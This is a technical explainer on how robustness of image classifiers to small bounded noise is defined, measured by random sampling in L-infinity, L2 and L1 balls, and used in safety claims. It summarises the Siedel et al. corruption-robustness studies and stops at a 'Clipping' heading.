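# Robustness of image classifiers to small bounded noise: how it is defined, measured by sampling, and used in safety claims

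## What it means for a classifier to be robust to bounded noise

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "lorry" or "pneumonia". A classifier is robust to bounded noise if its label for an image stays the same whenever the image changes by no more than a stated amount. Robustness matters for safety because cameras and file formats alter images slightly before a classifier receives them, and because people sometimes alter images on purpose.

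An image is represented as a list x of d numbers, where d is called the image dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each between 0 and 1, so d is 3,072. The classifier g computes a score for each class from x and returns the class with the highest score, g(x). A perturbation δ is a second list of d numbers, added to x value by value to give the perturbed image x′ = x + δ. A δ of 0.01 everywhere makes the image very slightly brighter, while a δ of 0.5 in one place and 0 elsewhere changes one colour of a single pixel a good deal.

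A perturbation is bounded if its size is at most some limit ε. Its size is measured by a norm, which assigns a single number to the whole list of pixel changes. Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. For example, a large change to one pixel is larger than a slight brightening of the whole image under the L-infinity norm, but it can be smaller under the L1 norm. Once a tester has picked a norm and ε, the images within distance ε of the original image x form the norm ball of radius ε around x.

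### Two questions about the same ball

A tester can ask whether any perturbation within the noise bound changes the prediction, or how often a random one does. The answers can be very different, because a perturbation that changes the prediction can exist even if random ones almost never change it.

Whether any perturbation does so is a matter of worst-case robustness, also known as adversarial robustness. In the form used by Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, a classifier g is robust at x within ε if

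g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A classifier is robust at an image only if it gives every perturbed version within the noise bound the same label as the original. A single exception violates this property, however unlikely that exception is, so finding a billion perturbed images that keep the label does not prove robustness.

To ask how often, the tester needs one more ingredient: a noise distribution, meaning the rule for drawing random perturbations. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, call it the input model, and one of their examples is to draw uniformly from the ball, so that equal volumes get equal chances. With y as the correct label, the failure rate at x is

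q = P( g(x + δ) ≠ y ), with δ drawn from the noise distribution,

and probabilistic robustness is 1 − q. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, gives it a long-run reading: the share of harmless perturbations in an endless series of independent draws. A value of q means nothing until someone states the distribution and the radius that go with it. Change either, and q can change although the classifier is the same.

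If g is robust at x in the worst-case sense and g(x) is correct, then q = 0 for every noise distribution that stays inside the ball. It is harder to infer worst-case robustness from sampled noise, because no finite number of draws can show that q is exactly zero. A test with no failures shows only that q is probably small, and even when q is small, some perturbations in the ball may still cause errors.

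### A wedge in two dimensions

An image with two grey pixels can be plotted as a point on a plane, with the first pixel's value on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. Under the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, the ball of radius ε around an image x is a disc. Suppose the classifier labels every point in the disc correctly except those in a thin wedge between two straight lines that leave x one degree apart. The wedge extends from a distance of ε/2 to the edge of the disc.

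This classifier is not worst-case robust at x, because a perturbation of about half the allowed size changes the prediction if it points in the right direction. But its failure rate q under uniform noise is only about 0.21%. A one-degree wedge covers 1/360 of the disc, and cutting off the inner half of its length removes a quarter of its area, so q is 0.75/360. A tester who draws 100 perturbations has an 81% chance of finding no failure. If the wedge is narrowed to a hundredth of a degree, the nearest failure is still the same distance from x, but even a tester who draws 10,000 perturbations has an 81% chance of finding no failure.

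The edges of the wedge are part of the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes. Worst-case robustness depends on the distance from x to the nearest point on that surface, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) uses this distance as its measure. The failure rate depends on how much of the ball lies on the wrong side of the surface.

Nobody can draw the equivalent picture for 3,072 dimensions, but *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes something similar in trained networks. Around ordinary images there are low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by random sampling but easy to find with a directed search.

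### Noise without intent, and people who search

Most processes that alter an image do not depend on which classifier will receive it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists the usual examples, including graininess from low light, pixels corrupted by bit errors, and artefacts from JPEG compression. Quantization, which rounds pixel values to a limited set of levels, is another. Its rounding errors therefore cause a misclassification only by chance. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) predicted from theory that image classifiers withstand quantization well, in agreement with earlier experiments.

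Perturbations that no attacker chose can still cause errors. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested a common network, ResNet-18, on colorectal tissue images with nine classes. Its clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that it classified correctly, was 90.68%. Its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% under simulated defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. Blur is not noise drawn from a norm ball, so these figures don't directly measure q for small bounded noise.

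An adversarial attack is a search for a perturbation in the ball that changes the prediction. The attacker usually works from the loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows how to change each pixel value to increase the loss fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, returns to the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. Where the loss rises toward a region of misclassified images, a few steps reach that region, and its width hardly matters. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the result with a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly and a copy that it labels differently, though a person can't tell the two apart. Szegedy and colleagues found such a copy for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied.

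Classifiers other than neural networks also have this weakness. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) ran gradient-based attacks on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, as well as neural networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) adds that even linear classifiers have the problem.

Adversarial training is the best-known defence. At each training step, the developer runs an attack on the current classifier and trains it on the perturbed images with their correct labels, which tends to push the decision boundary away from the training images. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods across 229 models and found that adversarial training generally lowered the failure rate under random noise too, but also reduced accuracy on clean images.

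Attackers also change their methods when a defence works. Biggio and Roli (2017) describe in *Wild Patterns* how spammers began putting their text in attached images around 2005 to get past text filters. Filter makers added software that read text in images, and spammers then covered the images with noise patterns to stop the software from reading them. A test distribution fixed in advance would have been out of date after each change.

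### How much failure is acceptable

Webb and colleagues consider a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. They argue that nobody is likely to train one that never fails, and that such a network would probably be too large for a formal proof. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy the network it has. Calling it "not robust" is of little use for that decision, because the label applies equally to a classifier that fails on one draw in a billion and one that fails on one in ten. Most applications tolerate some risk, so it should be enough to show that the failure rate q is below a threshold.

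Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, make the related point that the images close to x are not all equally likely to occur, and a failure on a very unlikely one may be acceptable in practice. Zhao connects this to safety engineering, which already uses rates, such as the probability that an emergency shutdown system fails when needed. *Probabilistically robust learning*, a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), applies the idea to training by requiring robustness to most perturbations rather than all.

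Whether a small q is acceptable depends on how often the classifier runs and what a single error can do. Suppose q is one in a million for every image and a camera delivers ten images a second. The classifier then returns a wrong label about once every 28 hours on average. That may be acceptable if the next image corrects the error, but not if one wrong label opens a valve.

The failure rate predicts how often the classifier will fail in service only if perturbations in service resemble the ones in the test. An attacker can search for a point in the wedge instead of drawing uniformly from the disc. If they can reproduce that perturbation exactly, they can use it every time, and the failure rate for the same image and classifier rises from 0.21% to 100%. So where someone may search for failures, a single one is enough to matter, however low the measured rate.

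Keeping the classifier secret only partly protects it. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair number of the perturbations made for one network also caused errors in networks with a different design or different training images. Biggio and Roli describe attackers who exploit this by training a substitute classifier, attacking it, and using the resulting inputs against the secret one.

Supporters of the probabilistic view mostly concede the point. Zhao describes the worst-case view as particularly relevant in malicious contexts, and Mangal and colleagues propose their property only for non-adversarial settings. The remaining dispute about a given system is largely over the factual question of whether anyone with a motive could choose the perturbation. Someone clearly could for a camera that reads number plates, but probably not for a machine that sorts bottles inside a factory.

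Even the bottle sorter needs to be tested with a noise distribution similar to its own camera's, and uniform draws from a ball may not be similar enough. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown. That makes the test possible, but the result then measures robustness under the standard distribution, and someone has to argue separately that it also applies in the factory.

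### Stable is not the same as correct

The worst-case definition measures stability by comparing g(x′) with g(x), the classifier's prediction for the unperturbed image, whereas the failure rate measures correctness by comparing g(x + δ) with the correct label y. If the classifier labels the unperturbed image correctly, the two comparisons agree, because any changed prediction is wrong. They can differ on an image that it already mislabels. If noise never changes the prediction for such an image, the classifier is perfectly stable there, but its failure rate q is 1. On a test set where its clean accuracy is 90%, a classifier whose predictions never change under noise therefore has a stability of 100% and an average failure rate of 10%.

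*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example of this. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on unperturbed data. But every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label, so an attacker can always change the classifier's answer, and its error rate under attack is 100%. A classifier that always returns "positive" is useless because it ignores its input, but an attacker can't change its answer, so its error rate is 50% with or without an attack.

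The same paper expresses the error rate under attack as the sum of the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation and the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The remaining share is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the ball.

Published definitions differ in whether they compare the prediction on a noisy image with the correct label or with the prediction on the clean image. Hendrycks and Dietterich score correct labels in one of their benchmarks and unchanged predictions in the other. Zhao's formula scores unchanged predictions. The formula in PRBench scores correct labels, but the explanation beneath it refers to a prediction that "remains unchanged". Readers of a robustness figure should check which comparison the tester made and look for the clean accuracy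 beside it. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by running the noise test only on images that the classifier labels correctly without noise, and reporting how many images were excluded.

### Where the definitions came from

Biggio and Roli trace the study of deliberate perturbation to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past linear filters while keeping the message readable. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks had the same problem and named the perturbed images "adversarial examples". *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined robustness to uniform random noise alongside robustness to the smallest label-changing perturbation.

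Webb and colleagues then used the probability of failure itself as a measure of robustness. In the same year, *PROVEN* (2018) adapted existing worst-case proof methods to random noise in a norm ball. Allowing even a small probability of failure greatly increased the radius it could certify.

Mangal and colleagues introduced the term "probabilistic robustness" for a slightly different property. Their definition requires that, for most random pairs of nearby real-world inputs, the outputs differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. Later authors used the term for robustness to random noise around a single image. Zhao calls the original property "probabilistic Lipschitzness".

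## Choosing the norm and the size of the noise

A tester has to choose a norm and a radius before sampling any noise. The same classifier can pass a test in one norm ball and fail it in another, so the tester needs to give a reason for the choice that readers can check.

### What each norm permits

If δᵢ is the change to pixel value number i, the three usual norms are

- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|
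- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)
- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|

The L2 and L1 norms are both given by the formula (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), with p equal to 2 and 1. The L-infinity norm is the limit of this formula as p goes to infinity.

An L-infinity limit lets every pixel value change at once, as long as none changes by more than ε. An L2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes. With a radius of 0.5 and 3,072 pixel values, one value can change by 0.5, or all of them by 0.009. An L1 limit caps the total amount of change. With the same radius, one value can still change by 0.5, but if all of them change equally, each can change by only 0.00016. That is far less than 1/255, the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so an L1 limit of this size allows large changes to only a few pixels.

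Here are two perturbations of a 32 by 32 colour image, measured in all three norms:

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| One value changes by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the L2 size is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072 (about 55.4), and the L1 size is 8/255 times 3,072. In the second row only one value changes, so the norms are equal. The single-value change is 16 times larger than the whole-image change under L-infinity, but 193 times smaller under L1.

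Distances measured on a trained network differ just as much between norms. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) used attacks to estimate how far an image must move before the prediction changes. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. For an ordinarily trained network, the mean distance was 0.0052 in L-infinity, 0.146 in L2 and 3.66 in L1. The L1 distance is about 700 times the L-infinity distance.

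### Which ball fits inside which

At equal radius, the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, and the L2 ball lies inside the L-infinity ball. This follows from

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁.

The first inequality holds because the square of the largest change is one of the terms in the L2 sum. The second holds because squaring the L1 sum gives the L2 sum plus products that can't be negative.

The squared L2 norm is a sum of d terms, each at most the square of the largest change, so ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂. Both bounds are reached when every value changes by the same magnitude. At d = 3,072, an L2 ball must therefore have 55.4 times the radius of an L-infinity ball to contain it, and an L1 ball must have 3,072 times the radius.

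The radii most often used for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity, and neither ball contains the other. A proof that no perturbation within the L2 radius changes the prediction also covers the L1 ball of radius 0.5, but it covers the L-infinity ball only up to a radius of 0.009, or about 2.3/255. A proof for the L-infinity radius covers the L2 ball only up to a radius of 0.031, because an L2 perturbation can change a single value by the full L2 radius.

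Failure rates do not carry over even in this limited way. We can infer almost nothing about a smaller ball from a low failure rate q in a large ball that contains it, because the smaller ball may hold a negligible share of the volume. In ten dimensions, the L-infinity ball has about 402 times the volume of the L2 ball of the same radius, and the L2 ball has 9,037 times the volume of the L1 ball. (A table by Siedel and colleagues swaps these two ratios.) In 3,072 dimensions, the ratio of the L-infinity ball's volume to the L2 ball's has more than 4,000 digits, so a classifier could fail almost everywhere in the L2 ball without visibly affecting q in the L-infinity ball.

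### Where a radius comes from

Many testers use the conventional radii, which on CIFAR-10 and similar benchmarks are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. This makes their results comparable with published ones, which is useful for ranking training methods. Comparability is a weak reason to use these radii in a safety claim, because they come from research on attacks and have no connection with a particular camera or hazard.

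The L2 convention also does not transfer to larger images. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 radius of 0.5 allows each value to change by only a third of a brightness level if the change is spread evenly. Siedel and colleagues adjusted for this by using an L2 radius of 0.5 for faint noise on CIFAR images and 2 on the larger TinyImageNet images. They kept the L-infinity radius at 0.01 for both.

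Another justification for a given noise size is that people cannot see the change it makes to a picture. If two pictures look identical to a person, a classifier should give them the same label. Researchers have linked 8/255 to the threshold of visibility, but Siedel and colleagues point out that an exact threshold is difficult to justify. What people notice depends on the picture, the screen and the viewing distance.

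Norms are also a poor guide to what people notice, because they ignore the direction of each change and its place in the image. Adding 0.03 to every value makes a picture slightly brighter, while adding it to a random half of the values and subtracting it from the rest makes the picture grainy. All three norms give both changes the same size. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, yet at a sharp edge between black and white it changes values by 1, the largest change possible. Some similarity measures follow human perception more closely, but Siedel and colleagues knew of no robustness evaluation that had used them to set the distance.

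Robustness to noise too faint for people to see would be a weak requirement, even if the visibility threshold were exact. People can read a number plate in a grainy photograph, and a safety engineer would want the classifier to read it too. Faint noise is useful as a minimum test that any classifier should pass.

For a particular product, the best starting point is usually the noise the equipment is known to produce. Rounding is the easy case because it gives an L-infinity radius directly. An ordinary image file stores each value at one of 256 levels, so rounding moves a value by at most half a step, or 0.002. Rounding to only 16 levels moves a value by up to 0.033, slightly more than 8/255.

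Sensor noise is harder to bound because it often has no strict maximum. Suppose each pixel value varies independently around its true value, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A noisy image lies within an L-infinity ball only if every one of its values is within the radius. With a radius of 3σ, 99.7% of values are, but an image has 3,072 values, so about eight fall outside on average and only about one noisy image in 4,000 lies in the ball. To include 99% of noisy images, the radius has to be about 4.65σ in L-infinity or about 57σ in L2.

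A radius derived from one noise source applies only to that source, and the norm must also suit the source. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* pairs L-infinity noise with rounding and L1 noise with "salt and pepper" noise, in which scattered pixels turn black or white. The L-infinity pairing is natural, but the L1 pairing is doubtful for random tests because a random draw from an L1 ball usually changes nearly every pixel a little. Setting some pixels directly to 0 or 1 is a better test for dead pixels.

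Researchers can also avoid committing to one radius by reporting the distance at which each image's prediction changes. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov compare a classifier that withstands every perturbation just short of the chosen radius with one that withstands none. If attacks at that radius succeed on every image for both classifiers, both have a robust accuracy of 0%. The distances would show the difference, and readers could apply a different radius later. Someone who has to accept or reject a product still needs a threshold.

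### Using the distance between classes

The tester can also use the data to choose a radius. Suppose the closest two images with different labels are a distance 2r apart. If the required radius is larger than r, the image halfway between them lies in the balls around both images and would need two labels, so no classifier can meet the requirement. At any radius below r the balls do not overlap, so a perfect result is at least possible on those images.

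*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured this separation in L-infinity on four image collections. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between two training images of different classes was 0.212, and between a test image and a training image of another class it was 0.220. Both are about seven times the conventional radius of 0.031. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves by construction that, for any separated dataset, some network labels every image correctly under every perturbation up to r.

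That network works by finding the nearest stored image, so the proof does not show that it would label new images well. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image may lie closer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own class, even when the classes are well separated. A nearest-image classifier would then mislabel it even without noise.

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness of Machine Learning Classifiers*, turned the idea into a noise test. They set the radius at half the smallest separation, which for CIFAR-10 is 0.106, or 27/255, and added uniform L-infinity noise up to that limit. Their score is

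MSCR = (A_noisy − A_clean) / A_clean,

where A_clean is the clean accuracy and A_noisy the accuracy on the noisy images. MSCR stands for "minimal separation corruption robustness". A negative value is the relative loss of accuracy that a better classifier could in theory have avoided.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of noise, 20 times for each amount. Without noise in training, mean accuracy fell from 91.7% on clean images to 59.3% on noisy ones, an MSCR of −35.4%. After training with noise up to 0.07, accuracy was 88.6% on clean images and 88.3% on noisy ones. This almost eliminated the drop, but clean accuracy was three percentage points lower than without noise in training. Training with noise up to 0.106 gave a positive MSCR of 2.5%, because noise corrected more classifications than it spoiled. They favour the explanation that misclassified images tend to lie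 near the decision boundary, where a small change can move them to the correct side.

The class separation gives the radius a clear meaning, but the experiment produced no evidence that this radius is special. Accuracy did not stay high below it and drop sharply above it, and other noise levels could also distinguish the more robust networks. The radius also did not help in choosing the training noise. Mean clean accuracy was highest with training noise of 0.01, about a tenth of the radius, and even that small gain over ordinary training was not statistically significant. If an application has known corruptions, Siedel and colleagues recommend testing with those.

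The smallest separation also depends on only two images, and adding images to a collection can reduce it but never increase it. SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, contains a duplicated image with conflicting labels, which makes its separation zero. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports a separation of 0.094 after removing three of the 73,257 images. Images from a working camera may well contain more such cases than a cleaned benchmark.

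The average distance between classes is less sensitive to one bad label than the minimum distance. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* compares perturbations with the average distance from a training image to the opposite class, and describes a classifier as not robust if much smaller perturbations change its predictions. But the average doesn't ensure that the balls around images from different classes stay apart, so it cannot replace the minimum as a limit on the radius.

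Even a radius below r may be too large for a worst-case requirement. At a radius of 0.106, a perturbation can darken an object by 0.1 and brighten its background by 0.1. If the object was only 0.2 brighter than the background, it disappears, and the original label is no longer clearly correct. Random noise hardly ever does this, so a radius that is too large for a worst-case requirement can still be reasonable for a test with random noise.

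### Nine norms and three networks

In May 2023, Siedel and colleagues at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and the University of Stuttgart published a broader comparison of random noise in different norms. Their interest comes from machinery regulation, which requires manufacturers to assess the probability and severity of hazardous failures.

The study used nine values of p: 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 50, 200 and infinity. Values below 1 do not strictly give norms. The study defines L0 noise as setting a chosen share of the pixel values to 0 or 1. The researchers trained three common network designs (WideResNet, DenseNet and ResNeXt) on CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

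To test the minimum requirement, they selected six kinds of noise that were invisible or nearly so, judging by eye from a small set of examples. For the CIFAR images these included L1 noise with radius 25, L2 noise with radius 0.5 and L-infinity noise with radius 0.01. They then computed the imperceptible corruption error,

iCE = [(E₁ − E_clean) + … + (E₆ − E_clean)] / (6 · E_clean),

where E_clean is the error rate on clean images and E₁ to E₆ are the error rates under the six kinds of noise.

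A standard DenseNet on CIFAR-100 had an iCE of 12.41%, which is the increase in error relative to the clean error rate. The noise raised the error rate from 23.21% to about 26.1% on average, or roughly three extra errors per 100 images. On CIFAR-10 the same design had a higher iCE, 17.2%, but its clean error was only 5.37%, so the noise added less than one error per 100 images. On TinyImageNet the iCE was 1.4%. Because iCE is relative, an accurate classifier can score worse than an inaccurate one while making fewer extra mistakes. A safety assessor should therefore ask for the error rates themselves.

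Training on any kind of random noise except L0 brought the iCE close to zero. General methods of varying the training images reduced it less. The study describes networks trained with these methods as equally vulnerable, but this is too strong for some of them. TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen change, such as a rotation, to each training image, lowered DenseNet's iCE on CIFAR-100 to 9.0%. AugMix, which blends several changed copies of each image, lowered it to 3.6%.

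### What carries over from one kind of noise to another

The study also measured error rates under ten strengths of noise in each of the nine norms, and under 19 simulated camera, weather and processing corruptions from the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich. Four of the 19 are themselves noise, so a separate average leaves them out. These are the error rates in percent for DenseNet on CIFAR-100:

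| Training noise (radius) | Clean images | Noise in nine norms | All 19 corruptions | Corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.21 | 53.70 | 51.33 | 46.19 |
| L0 (1% of values) | 24.08 | 45.57 | 47.32 | 45.76 |
| L1 (50) | 25.68 | 41.86 | 47.78 | 45.11 |
| L2 (1) | 24.77 | 44.06 | 48.92 | 45.71 |
| L-infinity (0.02) | 25.05 | 43.79 | 48.63 | 45.47 |
| L-infinity (0.04) | 28.89 | 37.41 | 47.69 | 47.04 |
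| L0, L2 and L-infinity mixed | 26.04 | 28.38 | 39.31 | 41.75 |
| All nine, weaker noise | 24.60 | 29.88 | 40.30 | 41.73 |

Robustness to random noise carried over well between all norms except L0. Training on L0 noise protected mainly against L0 noise, and training on any other single norm did not protect effectively against L0 noise. Among the other norms, the lower ones were better for training. Networks trained on L0.5 or L1 noise withstood L-infinity noise better than networks trained on L-infinity noise.

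This is compatible with the containment results, where a guarantee in one norm shrinks by a factor of 55 or more in another, because those factors allow for the worst perturbation in each ball. Random draws from the different balls are much more similar in size. In 3,072 dimensions, random L-infinity noise with radius 0.01 almost always has an L2 size near 0.32, and random L1 noise with radius 25 has an L2 size of about 0.64. Both are close to 0.5, the L2 radius in the same set of faint noises.

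Siedel and colleagues measured how much pairs of norm balls overlap by drawing 1,000 points from each ball and counting how many also lay in the other. For L1 and L2, most of one ball's points lay in the other at most radii. L0 noise and the L2 ball almost never shared points. They concluded that testing random noise under many Lp norms with p above zero is largely redundant. This does not extend to attacks, because an attacker looks for exactly those perturbations that one ball contains and another excludes. A worst-case claim therefore needs separate evidence for each norm, or a radius small enough that the ball lies inside one the evidence already covers.

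Noise training helped much less against blur, fog and the other corruptions that are not noise. Training with a single norm lowered DenseNet's error on these by about two percentage points at most, and stronger L-infinity noise raised it. Mixed noise lowered it by more than four points. On TinyImageNet, averaged over the three designs, no single norm gave a significant improvement on the corruption benchmark, and the best mixture reduced errors on the corruptions other than noise by only 0.79 points.

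Training with noise usually reduced clean accuracy. Averaged over the designs and both CIFAR collections, the mixture of L0, L2 and L-infinity noise added 1.79 points to the clean error rate, and the weaker mixture of all nine added 1.06. On TinyImageNet, the weaker mixture reduced clean error by 0.14 points. Noise can also interfere with other training methods. Adding the three-norm mixture to TrivialAugment cut DenseNet's error under random noise on CIFAR-100 from 42.71% to 25.34%, but raised its error on the corruptions other than noise from 33.25% to 37.40%.

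### Later results from the group

The 2024 paper tested whether this kind of training also moves the decision boundary further away. A CIFAR-10 network trained with random noise and two other augmentation methods had about twice the mean attack distance of the standard network (0.0102 against 0.0052 in L-infinity, and 0.305 against 0.146 in L2). The larger distances are still below the conventional radii of 0.031 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. An adversarially trained network reached 1.78 in L2. Because the comparison added three augmentation methods at once, it does not show how much of the gain came from noise.

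In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (December 2025), Siedel, Regmi and colleagues trained classifiers with TrivialAugment, partly on computer-generated images redrawn with the textures of paintings. On TinyImageNet this raised accuracy under 15 common corruptions from 24.67% to 49.26%. When they also added random noise and blanked out parts of the training images, accuracy under corruption fell to 48.36% and clean accuracy fell from 73.07% to 71.8%. On CIFAR-10 the same addition raised accuracy under corruption from 91.35% to 92.41% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.21 points.

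## Drawing random noise within the bound

After choosing a norm and a radius ε, a tester draws perturbations from the resulting ball, usually uniformly. The simple sampling method for L-infinity does not work for L2 or L1. Ordinary image processing can also change the noise before it reaches the classifier, without producing an error message.

### A sampler for each norm

The L-infinity ball is a box, so the tester draws each of the d changes δᵢ independently and uniformly between −ε and ε.

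The L2 ball is round. A tester could draw from the surrounding box and discard every perturbation with an L2 size above ε, but in ten dimensions this keeps only about one draw in 402, and in 3,072 dimensions the program would never finish. Calafiore, Dabbene and Tempo (2000), in *Randomized Algorithms for Probabilistic Robustness with Real and Complex Structured Uncertainty*, describe the cost of sampling through a larger set as "an exponential rejection rate". The practical method draws a direction and a length separately:

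1. Draw d independent values z₁, …, z_d from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Divide them all by ‖z‖₂, which gives a perturbation of L2 size 1.
3. Draw U uniformly between 0 and 1, and multiply the perturbation by ε · U^(1/d).

Every direction is equally likely, because the probability density of z depends only on its length. The volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d, so the fraction of the ε-ball within distance r of its centre is (r/ε)^d. The exponent 1/d gives the length ε · U^(1/d) exactly this distribution. Without the exponent, half of the draws would be shorter than ε/2.

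For L1 the tester replaces the normal values with values from a Laplace distribution, whose density depends on the absolute value:

1. Draw d magnitudes from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and give each a random sign.
2. Divide them all by the sum of the magnitudes.
3. Multiply by ε · U^(1/d), as before.

An equivalent shortcut is to draw one extra exponential magnitude, include it in the sum, and multiply by ε alone in step 3.

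Both procedures are cases of a general method from control engineering, published in *Uniform Sample Generation in ell_p Balls for Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (Calafiore, Dabbene and Tempo, 1998). Siedel and colleagues used it for their noise with p between 0 and infinity. For each pixel value, the program draws G from a gamma distribution with shape 1/p and scale 1, and changes the pixel value by G^(1/p) with a random sign. It then divides the vector of changes by its p-norm and multiplies by ε · U^(1/d). Before the division, each signed change has a density proportional to exp(−|x|^p), so the joint density depends only on the p-norm. With p = 1 the magnitudes are exponential, and with p = 2 the signed changes are standard normal up to a constant factor, which the division removes.

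### Almost every draw has nearly the full size

In a two-dimensional disc, half of all uniform draws lie within 71% of the radius. In a ball of dimension d = 3,072, half lie beyond 99.977% of the radius, and only about 5% lie within 99.9% of it. These percentages are the same for all three norms because the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d.

Leaving out U, which samples only the surface of the ball, is therefore almost the same as sampling the whole ball. The average size of the noise differs by 0.03%. Siedel and colleagues replaced U with a different distribution for their imperceptible noise. At this dimension, the replacement hardly matters unless it often produces values extremely close to zero.

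This also limits what a result at one radius covers. A test at an L2 radius of 0.5 in effect tests only noise of about that size, because the chance that a draw has a size below 0.4 is about one in 10^298. Larger noise usually causes more errors, so the full size is usually the hardest case, but a tester who wants the failure rate at 0.4 has to sample again at 0.4.

The L2 size of a draw is also nearly constant when the ball belongs to another norm, because it comes from a sum of thousands of squares. A value drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has an average square of ε²/3, so a typical L-infinity draw has an L2 size of ε√(d/3). In the L1 ball each magnitude follows an exponential distribution almost exactly, with mean ε/d and average square 2ε²/d², so the L2 size is about ε√(2/d). These are typical draws for three of the faint kinds of noise that Siedel and colleagues used on CIFAR images:

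| Ball | L2 size | L1 size | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, radius 0.01 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 0.0050 | 0.010 |
| L2, radius 0.5 | 0.50 | 22.1 | 0.0072 | 0.033 |
| L1, radius 25 | 0.64 | 25.0 | 0.0081 | 0.07 |

The radii differ by a factor of 2,500, but the L2 sizes differ by a factor of only two, and the average change to a pixel value differs by a factor of about 1.6.

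An L1 radius of 25 allows an attacker to turn 25 black pixel values white and leave the other 3,047 unchanged. In a typical random draw, the largest change is about 0.07, and the chance that any of the 3,072 values changes by 0.5 or more is about 3 in 10^24. Perturbations that concentrate on a few values lie in the corners of the L1 ball, which contain very little of its volume because almost all the other values must be close to zero. Random draws therefore almost never land there, but an attacker can choose such a perturbation directly.

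### How to check the sampler

Checking only that no draw exceeds the radius would miss a sampler whose noise is far too small. A stricter check is to compute (‖δ‖/ε)^d for a few thousand draws, using the norm that defines the ball. If the lengths are right, the results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of about 0.5. A sampler that omits the exponent 1/d gives results that are almost all close to 0, and one that draws only from the surface gives 1 every time. The calculation needs double precision because raising a number to the power of 3,072 multiplies its relative rounding error by about 3,072.

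Errors in direction are easier to see in two dimensions. Siedel and colleagues plotted two-dimensional samples from their own program, which would reveal a large error. Counting the points that fall in a chosen region can reveal a smaller one. For example, if a programmer uses uniform values instead of normal ones in step 1 of the L2 method, the draws point towards the corners of the surrounding square too often. The condition |δ₁| + |δ₂| ≤ ε then holds for 61.4% of points, compared with 63.7% in a correct sample from the disc. Ten thousand draws are enough to detect this difference.

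A dummy classifier can check the whole test program. It receives a uniformly grey image and reports an error whenever the first pixel value has risen by more than a set threshold. The right failure rate is known in advance:

- L-infinity, threshold ε/2: 25%
- L2, threshold ε/√d: 15.9%
- L1, threshold ε/d: 18.4%

If the program reports something else, either the sampler is wrong or a later step changes the noise. The tester can find the step by saving the array that reaches the classifier, converting it back to pixel values from 0 to 1, and subtracting the original image.

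### Clipping

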